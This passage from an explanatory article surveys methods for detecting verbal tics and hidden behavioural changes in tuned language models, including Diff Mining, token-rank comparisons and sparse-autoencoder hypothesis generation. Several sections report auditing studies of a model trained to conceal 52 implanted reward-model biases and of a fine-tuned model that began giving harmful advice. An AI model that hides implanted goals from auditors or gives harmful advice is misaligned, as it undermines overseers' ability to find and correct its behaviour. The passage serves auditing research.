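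Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can achieve. Drift by their definition also increases when a model becomes nearly certain of one answer, even if its reasoning stays in plain English, so the proof doesn't show that strange words are necessary. They acknowledge that a reward that is acceptable in practice may need very little drift.

In their experiments, separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data developed different linguistic habits. If o3's vocabulary were simply the most efficient way to reason, repeated runs should tend to arrive at it again. Different vocabularies across runs would suggest that chance plays a large part in which words a model adopts.

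Random drift alone doesn't explain all the evidence, though. DeepSeek found that rewarding its R1 model for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance. Preventing a purely random change should not reduce performance. The reduction was small, so it is only weak evidence that models reason better in a private language.

### Removing the words

Deleting the odd words and letting the model continue tests more directly whether they do anything. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. But nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, traced the results for DeepSeek R1 to runs that apparently used a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, from a single hosting provider. Some of the illegible text may therefore have come from how the provider ran the model,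 which training checkpoints would not reveal.

Even with a correctly configured model, a drop in performance after deleting the odd words could have more than one cause. Jose, who commented on 1a3orn's typology as Jozdien, expects the odd tokens to be slightly useful, but notes that deleting them also leaves the model with text unlike its usual reasoning. A control could delete the same number of ordinary words from the same chains of thought. If accuracy fell from 80% to 74% without the odd words and to 75% without the ordinary ones, most of the loss would probably come from disrupting the text. Outsiders can't run this test on o3 because they don't have access to its full reasoning.

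### The history of "wait" in open models

With open models, researchers can trace a reasoning word through every training stage and then test what it does. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherited, Not Invented* for "wait", which many reasoning models write before rechecking a step. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the word's rate on mathematics problems rose from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, an additional stage whose data included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the base model then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7.

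The frequency of "wait" more than doubled during reinforcement learning, but the reward does not seem to have created the habit. In 17 of 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that did not use the word, "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs. Someone with checkpoints only from the reinforcement learning would see just the increase, and could easily conclude that the reward had caused the habit.

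One small Qwen3 base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in the base model. If so, a word like "autop" could also be almost absent from the first checkpoint and still come from earlier training data.

To test what the word does, Kou and colleagues gave models two versions of the same partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error. They recorded how often "wait" or a similar word, such as "hmm" or "actually", appeared within the next two sentences. With HR as the rate after an error and FA as the rate after correct steps, they calculated

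d′ = z(HR) − z(FA) and c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FA)].

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so a rate of 50% gives 0. A higher d′ means that the word distinguishes errors from correct steps better, and a lower c means that the model writes it more readily in both cases. Some invented rates show why frequency alone isn't enough:

| Checkpoint | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
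|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| After training, version A | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After training, version B | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

The word becomes more common in both versions, but it becomes a better sign of an error only in version B. OLMo-3 changed in the same direction as version B. Its warnings became more sensitive to errors, and it gave them more readily.

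A similar experiment could test whether "watchers" refers to human monitors. Researchers could give a model the same task with and without a statement that nobody will read its reasoning. The statement should make the word less common if it refers to monitors, but should make little difference if the word is just a verbal habit.

Automated reading isn't yet a safe substitute for such tests. Kou and colleagues compared a language model's judgements of which passages were real revisions with human labels, and the two showed opposite trends.

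## Comparing next-token probabilities between base and tuned models

Comparing the next-token probabilities of a tuned model and its reference model covers the whole vocabulary at once, including words the tuned model almost never writes, so nobody has to notice a word such as "autop" before checking whether its probability has changed.

### Ranking a tuned model's words with its base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a simple form of this comparison to measure how much tuning changes a model. They gave 1,000 requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B and had it answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For each token in an answer, they gave the base version the request and the preceding part of the answer, then checked how highly the base version ranked that token.

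The base and tuned versions ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions, which Lin and colleagues call unshifted. At another 14.5%, the marginal positions, the tuned version's top token ranked second or third in the base version. At the remaining 7.8%, the shifted positions, it ranked fourth or lower. Across three pairs of models of this size, two of them tuned only by supervised fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5% to 7%, slightly below the 7.8% their averages imply for Llama 2.

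The tokens that shifted most often were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Great" (as in "Great question") and "Here" (as in "Here are some"). Others, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", belonged to refusals and warnings. "Rem", the start of "Remember", introduced a closing reminder. Factual words mostly didn't shift. For example, in an answer about a dog, "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were in unshifted positions.

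The base version could write quite different answers even though only a small share of tokens are shifted. A 200-token answer would contain about 16 shifted tokens. The base version gives each of these a probability of at most 25%, since three other tokens rank above it, so its chance of producing all 16 is at most one in four billion.

The share of shifted tokens is low partly because the base version predicts each token from the words the chat version has already written. It may be unlikely to start an answer with "Thank", but once that word is there, it is likely to continue with "you for reaching out". A stock phrase of five tokens may therefore count as one shifted token and four unshifted ones. Lin and colleagues also found that the two versions' predictions grew closer as an answer went on. After about five tokens, the chat version's token was on average among the base version's top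 five.

This makes the method good at finding stock openings, and a program can count which tokens shift most often without being given a list of words to check. But because it uses greedy decoding, the method misses any tic that never becomes the most probable next token. If tuning raises "goblin" from 0.1% to 1% at some position, the tuned model will not choose it there, so the program never looks up its rank. The method also misses changes at unshifted positions. A word that rises from 40% to 95% at such a position keeps the same rank, although the base model would have written something else most of the time.

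In any comparison with a base model, most of the shifted tokens are the normal vocabulary of an assistant. Lin and colleagues also gave base models a system prompt and as few as three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. On their evaluation, the prompted models matched or surpassed the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. A base model prompted this way would already assign higher probabilities to greetings and numbered lists, so using it as the reference should leave fewer shifted tokens to check for tics.

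### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models they had trained on reasoning and mathematics problems. The models already followed instructions before this training, so the reference was not a base model, and greetings and similar phrases should not account for the shifts. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to each question (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

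| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat version against base version | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning models after supervised fine-tuning, against the starting model | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning models after GRPO, against the starting model | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

In an answer of 1,000 tokens, about 55 would shift after supervised fine-tuning and only two after GRPO. The shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid" after supervised fine-tuning, and "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined" after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning taught the models the surface style of the training examples, while GRPO made targeted changes to how they reason.

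The word lists are weak evidence for that conclusion. Many reasoning problems require a count or a sum, so a model could learn to write "count" more often without reasoning any differently. The supervised models also received more training, about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, compared with 190 steps at a fifth of that rate for the GRPO models. More GRPO training might have shifted more tokens.

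GRPO probably still changes ranks less, because it trains on the model's own answers. It mostly reinforces tokens that the model already chooses fairly often, and these tend to rank near the top. But a long run can make a rare word common, as probably happened with o3's "disclaim", so the 0.2% figure may be much too low for commercial models, which are trained for far longer.

A low share of shifted tokens makes it easier to search for tics. In 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each from the GRPO models, only about 1,000 of the 500,000 tokens should be shifted. A program can sort these by word, and a person can read each one in context in a few hours.

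### Finding the positions where two models disagree most

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, mainly compare methods that describe differences in plain language, but they also tested one based on token probabilities. It gives each position the score

KL / (H(P) + H(Q)).

P and Q are the two models' next-token probabilities, KL is the divergence between them, and H is entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. The test then samples 20 continuations from each model and compares them.

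Dividing the KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. Suppose one model has a 95% chance of starting a bulleted list and a 5% chance of writing a plain sentence, and the other has the opposite preference. The KL divergence is 2.65 nats. Each model's entropy is about 0.2 nats, so the score is roughly 6.7. At the start of a metaphor, where hundreds of words are possible, each model might have an entropy of 5 nats. The same divergence would give a score of 0.27.

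Kempf and colleagues report that the test located points of disagreement, but that the differences it found were mostly low-level formatting patterns. They suggest that methods working on single tokens may inherently struggle to produce more abstract descriptions. The score may be part of the reason, since it favours positions where either a list or a sentence could begin. If the probability of "goblin" rose from 0.1% to 1% at the start of a metaphor and nothing else changed, the divergence would be 0.014 nats and the score about 0.0014.

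The 20 continuations are also too few to reliably show a rare consequence. A phrase that follows in 10% of continuations has an 88% chance of appearing at least once among 20, but the chance falls to 18% for a phrase that follows in 1%.

The method's lack of abstraction is a serious weakness when a developer is looking for flattery or dangerous advice, which can take many forms. Working on single tokens may be enough to find an overused word or format, since these are low-level patterns.

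### How Diff Mining counts raised logits

A word that becomes slightly more likely everywhere may never stand out at any one position. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such words by counting how often each token is among those that tuning has raised most. Neither model has to write anything. Both read the same reference corpus, usually random web pages from a collection called FineWeb, and for each token v after each context x the program calculates

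Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the tuned model − logit of v in the reference model.

A difference of 1 means the token's odds have risen by a factor of about 2.7, provided the other logits are unchanged. At each position, the program selects the K tokens with the largest differences. It then counts how often it selected each token across the corpus and reports the K tokens with the highest counts.

As a small example with invented numbers, take a vocabulary of four tokens, four positions and K = 2. The table gives the logit differences:

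| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Times in the top two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goblin" | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.53 |
| "however" | 2.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| "zephyr" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.95 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |

"Goblin" has the largest difference at only one position but is in the top two at all four, so it ranks first by count. "Zephyr" would rank first by average because of one extreme value. Kocher and colleagues found that taking the mean or median of the differences gave noisy results or none at all on their test models.

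A logit difference measures relative change, so it can reveal a change in the probability of a word even when that word is very unlikely. In one model that Kocher and colleagues examined, trained on documents about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. An increase of that size multiplies the odds by about 19, so if the reference model gave "cake" a chance of one in a million at some position, the tuned model would give it about 19 in a million. At that rate, a sample of 30,000 tokens would more likely than not contain no "cake". Subtracting the raw probabilities would also hide the change, because a common word that went from 30% to 31% would have a far larger difference.

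The sign of a logit difference doesn't by itself show whether a token became more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The logit for "applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, also rose at 20,179 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 0.67. Selecting the top K tokens avoids this problem because a shift common to all tokens doesn't change their order.

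Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 token positions of each, and a K of 100. They varied one setting at a time on a single small model and found that results were good with a few hundred or more texts, about ten or more positions, and a K of 100 or more. With the recommended settings, each model processes only 30,000 tokens, which is much less work than generating the hundreds of thousands of responses that counting rare words can require.

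Vocabularies often have 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so if the program picked 100 tokens at random at each position, any given token would come up at 0.05% to 0.1% of positions. The tokens that Diff Mining reports typically come up at 7% or more. But function words and digits also beat chance and reach the list, so someone still has to pick out the meaningful tokens. In the largest test, roughly a third of the 52 highest-ranked tokens were items such as "for", "with", "3" and "XYZ".

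### Separating the topics

A model may have changed in several unrelated ways, and a single ranked list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They arrange the logit differences in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and replace everything except the largest positive values in each row with zero. The program then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

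M ≈ W × H.

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that rise together, and W records how strongly each topic is present in each context. Here is a case that factorises exactly:

| Context | "cake" | "oven" | "code" | "script" | Weight of baking topic | Weight of coding topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
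| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The baking topic is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the coding topic is (0, 0, 1, 1). Context 4 is one part of each. With real data the fit is approximate, and the program minimises the squared error. The analyst has to choose the number of topics and can add a penalty that discourages a token from belonging to more than one topic.

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on false claims about baking and code comments. When they used five topics, one contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words such as "Script" and "Code". The separation was imperfect because "Cake" also appeared among the top ten tokens of three other topics.

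The remaining topics reflected form more than subject. One consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which matched the capitalised headings in the training documents. Another contained lower-case word endings, and the last contained miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation. A tendency to produce capitalised headings is the kind of unintended habit that a search for stylistic drift should find, though someone looking for hidden subjects would set these topics aside.

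The factorisation might also help detect habits spread across synonyms, though Kocher and colleagues didn't test this. If tuning has raised ten words for unsteady light in the same contexts, they could end up in one topic without anyone grouping them by meaning.

### Diluted training data

Minder and colleagues point out that many experiments of this kind use a model trained on a single narrow subject, which makes the change unrealistically easy to detect. They suggest mixing ordinary text into the training data. They also developed Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between two models' internal activity over a reference text and translates the result into tokens. The method can then add this difference to the tuned model's activity as it generates text, which reveals what the model learned in tuning.

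Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. Each version had been trained on invented documents recommending bad baking practices, such as using butter straight from the freezer and an oven at 450°F. For some versions, these documents were the only training data, while for others they were mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge which of the tokens each method found were relevant to the documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every proportion of ordinary text.

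Diff Mining also did better in a more practical test, in which an agent based on GPT-5 could question both the original and the tuned model and then had to say what the tuned one had learned. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. At every level of dilution, the agent's average score was higher with Diff Mining's tokens than with those from Activation Difference Lens. For Diff Mining, the agent was instructed to trust the token list over its own conversations with the models if they conflicted, so its score is partly another measure of the list's quality.

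Kocher and colleagues attribute the gap to how strong a signal each method needs. Activation Difference Lens needs a change large enough to dominate the average, and unrelated training text weakens that change. Diff Mining can use small changes among unlikely tokens. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only one small model and one subject.

Dilution also produced a misleading result. In many cases, adding more ordinary text made pornographic and vulgar tokens rise. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the text contained such language, and that earlier training had suppressed it in the original model. The change was therefore real, but the baking documents didn't cause it.

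### Signs of style in the token lists

Diff Mining's published scores don't show how well it finds verbal tics. The judge marked a token as relevant only if it related to the subject of the training documents, and was instructed to reject generic words. It would therefore have marked "however" as irrelevant even if tuning had made the word more probable.

The token lists are more encouraging. One list for a baking model begins with "Technique" and "professionalism" and also includes "Precision" and "Revolutionary". These words fit the promotional tone of the invented documents, one of which advertises "revolutionary technique". The model was trained to repeat a few false claims about cakes, but it evidently picked up some of the documents' writing style too.

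Another test used a model that had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile". Kocher and colleagues point out that the list of highest-ranked tokens included related words such as "selfies" and "photos". But about half of the top 20 began with a dash, including "—you" at 55.1% of positions and "—it" at 52.4%. The training examples may have contained many dashes, though Kocher and colleagues don't comment on this. Nobody set out to teach the model to use dashes, so they may be the closest thing in the results to an unintended tic.

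Diff Mining also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on examples of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The highest-ranked tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". The method found these tokens without a list of reasoning words. They resemble "wait", which Kou and colleagues traced through the training of open models.

Comparing models can also reveal a habit that a search of the training data would miss. One test model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on number sequences, so searching that data for "cat", the same kind of search OpenAI ran for "goblin", would have found nothing. In the model comparison, "cats" was still the highest-ranked token, at 11.7% of positions, and "kitten" and "furry" were also in the top 20.

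None of these models acquired its habits from a reward that unintentionally favoured a word. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was limited. Testing the method on successive checkpoints from reinforcement learning would show whether it can find a tic such as "goblin" early.

### Fifty-two hidden biases and the choice of text

The largest test used a model built for auditing exercises. Its developers started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, implanted 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and trained the model to conceal them. One belief is that reward models give recipes a higher score if they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Kocher and colleagues report that Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

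"AI" ranked first, which reflects the theme that all the biases share. "Kotlin", a programming language, was fifth, and "chocolate" was eighth. "Atomic", "aluminum" and "calcium" matched a bias toward giving the atomic number of any chemical element mentioned in an answer.

These matches are easier to make for someone who has seen the list of biases. At least 15 of the 52 concern a computer language, so the name of almost any well-known language would match one of them. "Tech" and "math" are also broad enough to fit many possible biases. A stricter test would give the tokens to people who had never seen the list and count how many biases they could describe.

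The tokens also depend on which texts the models read. Kocher and colleagues repeated the analysis with reasoning texts in several languages and with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The percentages show how often a token was among the 100 whose logits had risen most:

| Token | Web pages | Multilingual texts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | 4.9% or less | 6.3% |
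| "chocolate" | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| "color" | 7.0% or less | 16.8% | 6.2% or less |
| "odds" | 7.0% or less | 4.9% or less | 14.5% |

"Color" ranked first with the multilingual texts, along with colour words in several languages, such as "verde" and "couleur". This result matches a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word. "Odds" ranked fourth with the mathematics problems and matches a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Someone using only web pages would probably have missed both words, and someone using only the multilingual texts would have missed "Kotlin".

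Web pages are a reasonable start, but detecting a habit that appears in a particular setting requires texts from that setting. A search for ChatGPT's "goblin", for example, should include conversations that begin with the Nerdy prompt. The default of 30 positions may also be too short to detect a chat model's closing habits, since "Remember" is unlikely to follow the opening of a web page. Lin and colleagues' method uses answers that the tuned model has already written, which would provide such contexts.

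An auditor who finds the right token may still learn little about the behaviour behind it. "Kotlin", for example, doesn't show that the tuned model is biased against nullable types, which let a variable hold no value. To discover that, the auditor would have to ask both models for Kotlin code, compare the answers, and know what good Kotlin code looks like. "Chocolate" is a better clue, because asking for a few recipes could expose the bias.

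Some tokens may reflect the wording of the training material more than any behaviour. On the mathematics problems, "push" ranked among the top ten tokens. None of the listed biases involves pushing, but the description of one about unnecessary decimals includes the example "Do 15.0 push-ups".

### Access to logits and a shared tokenizer

Developers can run Diff Mining on their own models, and outsiders can run it on open ones. Commercial services usually reveal much less. Some return log-probabilities, which work as well as logits because the two differ by a constant at each position, so subtracting one model's values from the other's gives the same ranking. But a service may return them for only the five most likely tokens. The two models' top fives may then barely overlap, and a word whose chance has risen from one in a million to 19 in a million won't be in either. Kocher and colleagues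 suggest estimating the missing values or sampling many completions of the same prompt, but sampling would bring back the problem of rare words.

The two models must also share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A base model and its tuned version usually do, but two commercial releases may not. If one model treats "goblin" as a single token and the other divides it into "gob" and "lin", the word has no single pair of logits to subtract. Kocher and colleagues mention a possible way to align different tokenizers but haven't tested it with Diff Mining.

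Comparing single tokens makes phrases hard to find. "Voice barely above a whisper" is made of ordinary words, and the later ones become likely only after the earlier ones. Random web pages rarely contain "voice barely above", so they offer few chances to detect that "a whisper" has become more likely after it. The template "not X, but Y" is even harder to find because its fixed words are the sort that an analyst would dismiss as noise.

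Diff Mining, as Kocher and colleagues describe it, also reports only increases. A developer could reverse the subtraction to find words the model uses less often after tuning.

### From a raised logit to a word in an answer

A model may not use a word even when the word's logit has risen. "AI" was among the most raised tokens at 60.6% of positions in web text, but the model certainly mentions AI in fewer than 60.6% of its sentences. In the guessing game, the model was trained never to say "smile", yet the logits of words associated with smiling still rose.

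Logit diff amplification exaggerates a small change to show what it might lead to. It adds a multiple of the logit difference to the tuned model's logits as the model generates text. Suppose "cake" has a probability of one in a million in the base model and a logit difference of 2.94. Adding the difference three more times to the tuned model's logit would raise the probability to about 11% if the other logits stayed the same. In practice they change too, and Kocher and colleagues note that the amplification needed to bring out a very unlikely word may make the text incoherent.

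Counting words in ordinary output is still the most direct check, and a list from Diff Mining could make it more sensitive. In the earlier example of a search through 50,000 words, the z-score of 3.9 for "goblin" fell short of the strict threshold of about 4.9. Testing only the 100 words that Diff Mining ranked highest would lower the threshold to about 3.5 under the same correction, so "goblin" would pass if it were on the list. In the example based on OpenAI's first count, the number of responses needed from each release would fall from about 380,000 to about 210,000.

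## Clustering described differences between two models

Comparing descriptions of responses requires only the two models' answers to the same prompts, whereas Diff Mining needs logits. Comparing descriptions also avoids Diff Mining's trouble with templates such as "not X, but Y", because one description can cover many sentences that share no wording.

In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues, whose test of next-token probabilities had found mostly formatting differences, compared two methods for identifying how models' responses differ. In the description method, a language model describes how each pair of responses differs, and a program clusters the descriptions. In the autoencoder method, a program labels every response with thousands of concepts and finds those that are more common in one model's responses. Both methods produce a list of plain-language hypotheses, such as "Model A uses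 more tables".

### Describing pairs of responses

The description method builds on *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which gives GPT-4o small batches of prompts with two models' responses and asks for axes on which the responses differ, such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judge which response in each pair ranks higher on each axis. VibeCheck keeps an axis if the judges agree reasonably well and the axis separates the two models. It then looks for new axes in the pairs that the existing axes fail to tell apart.

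VibeCheck compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and found that Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier and used more bold and italic text. They also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. Dunlap and colleagues checked the system against an older study in which 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the differences those people had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and that it stuck more closely to the question than humans did.

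VibeCheck looks for new axes in only 20 pairs per round, too few to show a rare tic reliably. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between the two models' responses to each prompt.

Their program then replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in every description with the same placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" end up in the same cluster. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and clusters the embeddings. Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis. The program then restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the cluster's descriptions referred to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the program discards the cluster.

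The 65% rule is much stricter for large groups than for small ones. If two models behaved identically, each description would be equally likely to name either model. A group of 20 descriptions would still pass about 26% of the time, but a group of 100 would pass only about 0.4% of the time. Rare tics produce small groups, so the filter offers little protection against false alarms when looking for them. The hypotheses therefore need checking on new responses.

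### Labelling responses with a sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder method comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. As a language model reads text, it represents each token internally as a list of numbers, 8,192 of them in the case of Llama 3.3 70B. A single number in this list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every number is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from it:

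a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

Here x is the original list, a is the longer list and x̂ is the reconstruction. σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables of weights (W₁ and W₂) and the offsets (b₁ and b₂) to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty that keeps most numbers in a at zero. As a result, each number in a tends to become active for one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these numbers features.

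A language model labels a feature by reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, then describing what the first ten share. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 61,521 had labels. They suggest that the rest are missing because Goodfire, which released the autoencoder, removed many features connected with harmful content.

One model, which they call the reader, processes the responses of both models under comparison. The method therefore describes the text and needs no access to the inside of either model, unlike the OpenAI method that compares the features of a model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature, the program calculates

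share of model A's responses that activate it − share of model B's responses that activate it,

and selects the features with the largest differences. A language model writes better labels for these and summarises them as hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues estimate that generating hypotheses with language models alone costs two to eight times as much, partly because the program can reuse a response's features in later comparisons.

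Kempf and colleagues changed the method so that the reader sees the prompt as well as the response. The prompt can change the meaning of a response such as "Yes, you should do it", which could be advice to help a friend or to hurt one. They still count only the features that are active during the response.

Autoencoder features could help detect habits spread across synonyms, since a single feature for unsteady light would count "flickered" and "shimmering" together. But the method can find only concepts that have a feature. A feature for fantasy creatures would also respond to ordinary fairy tales, so a rise in it wouldn't show that "goblin" was responsible.

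Response length is a bigger problem, because the program counts a feature as present if it is active on any token of the response. Suppose a feature is active at random on one token in 500 in both models' writing. It will appear in about 63% of 496-token responses but only 13% of 68-token responses. These are the average lengths for one pair of models that Kempf and colleagues tested, so that pair could show a 50-point difference even if the concept occurred equally often per token in both models' writing.

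### A stock phrase in Tülu 3

Jiang and colleagues used the same features to find a verbal tic. They examined 10,000 examples from Tülu 3 8B's supervised fine-tuning data, looking for prompt features that tended to occur with particular response features. Prompt features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting tended to occur with a response feature for "hope". When they read the examples, they found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

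The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the examples. Tülu 3 learned it, but Meta's tuned version of the same base model (Llama 3.1 8B) never used it in the tests. Tülu 3 was most likely to use it when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and this pattern partly extended to programming questions with those features.

This is stronger evidence about verbal tics than a list of general differences in tone, because the search started without the phrase and ended with a test of the trained model. A language model that looked for correlations in the same data did not find it. However, the search compared prompts with responses in one dataset rather than the outputs of two models. It could find the cause only because Tülu's developers had published their training data.

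### The frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis

Having produced a list of hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues test each one on 500 new prompts. A language model acting as judge reads the hypothesis and the two responses, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. It chooses the response that fits better, or neither. Two figures summarise its verdicts:

frequency = pairs in which the judge chose a response / all pairs

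accuracy = pairs in which it chose the expected model's response / pairs in which it chose a response

An accuracy of 50% is what guessing would give. Earlier work, including that of Jiang and colleagues, instead used a single score based on how much more often the behaviour occurs in one model than in the other. With this judge, the equivalent is

(correct choices − incorrect choices) / all pairs = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

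Kempf and colleagues show the weakness of this score with two imaginary hypotheses, which would give these results on 500 pairs:

| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Correct choices | Incorrect choices | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but always right | 10% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Constant but barely better than guessing | 100% | 55% | 275 | 225 | 0.10 |

The combined score is the same, but the strength of the evidence differs. A judge who guessed would get at least 275 out of 500 right about once in 70 attempts, but would practically never get 50 out of 50. The rare hypothesis also gives a developer something specific to look for.

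A verbal tic usually resembles the rare hypothesis. VibeCheck measures how well an axis separates two models with a score of the same form as the combined score, and it discards any axis that scores below 0.05. An axis for a word that appeared in 1% of the tuned model's responses and never in the reference model's would score at most 0.01, so VibeCheck would discard it even if the judges were right every time.

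Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. For the interest rating, they told the models to penalise purely stylistic differences unless those differences clearly mattered. That may be sensible when looking for dangerous behaviour, but someone looking for tics should ignore the interest score, because it would rank many of them near the bottom.

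### Tables and equations in two versions of Gemini

As a realistic test, Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview released in September 2025. According to both methods, the preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version used more continuous prose. Google had not documented these differences.

The team then checked two of the changes by hand. The share of responses with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge found a difference in table use in 11.4% of the held-out pairs, and in 96.5% of those it said the preview's response used tables more. Kempf and colleagues take the closeness of 11.4% to the measured rise of 13.2 percentage points as a sign that judged frequencies reflect real rates. However, this is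 only one example, and tables are easier to spot than most features of a response.

The description method produced the hypothesis that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". For the same change, the autoencoder method produced the hypothesis that the preview uses more of the pipe and hyphen characters that mark a table's columns and header. These hypotheses scored 3.0 and 1.33 for abstraction, respectively, and the same gap appeared in all three experiments. The lower score is no disadvantage when searching for tics, because a developer can count pipe characters directly.

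Counting characters would probably have revealed the tables too. A small table can contain twenty pipes and ordinary prose contains almost none, so pipes would rank near the top of any list of frequency shifts. The descriptions are more useful for changes that have no fixed vocabulary, such as the stable version's preference for narrative.

Most hypotheses about the two Gemini models were less reliable than the one about tables. Their average accuracy was 63.4% with the description method and 72.3% with the autoencoder method, whereas both methods averaged above 87% in the two experiments on specially trained models. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the differences between releases were subtler or depended more on context. A developer comparing two releases, or two checkpoints from one training run, should expect accuracy closer to the Gemini figures.

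### A model trained on risky financial advice

Another experiment used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, and a version trained further on risky financial advice. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects as well. Both methods found this change, along with others:

| Method | What the tuned model does more | Frequency | Accuracy |
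|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Description | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Description | States false or unsupported information | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Autoencoder | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident or simplified solution | 17.2% | 96.5% |

The harmful-advice hypothesis from the description method applied to 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge chose the tuned model every time. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. This hypothesis is the most alarming finding in the experiment, but its combined score of 0.034 is below VibeCheck's threshold of 0.05, which would have removed it.

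The autoencoder's hypothesis about harmful advice applied five times as often, at 17.2%. The model and held-out prompts were the same, so the difference comes from the hypothesis's wording, which also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive. How often a hypothesis is judged to apply therefore depends partly on how it is worded. The roundabout wording may also be related to Goodfire's removal of features for harmful content, since both teams used a Goodfire autoencoder for the same layer of Llama 3.3 70B. Kempf and colleagues don't test this.

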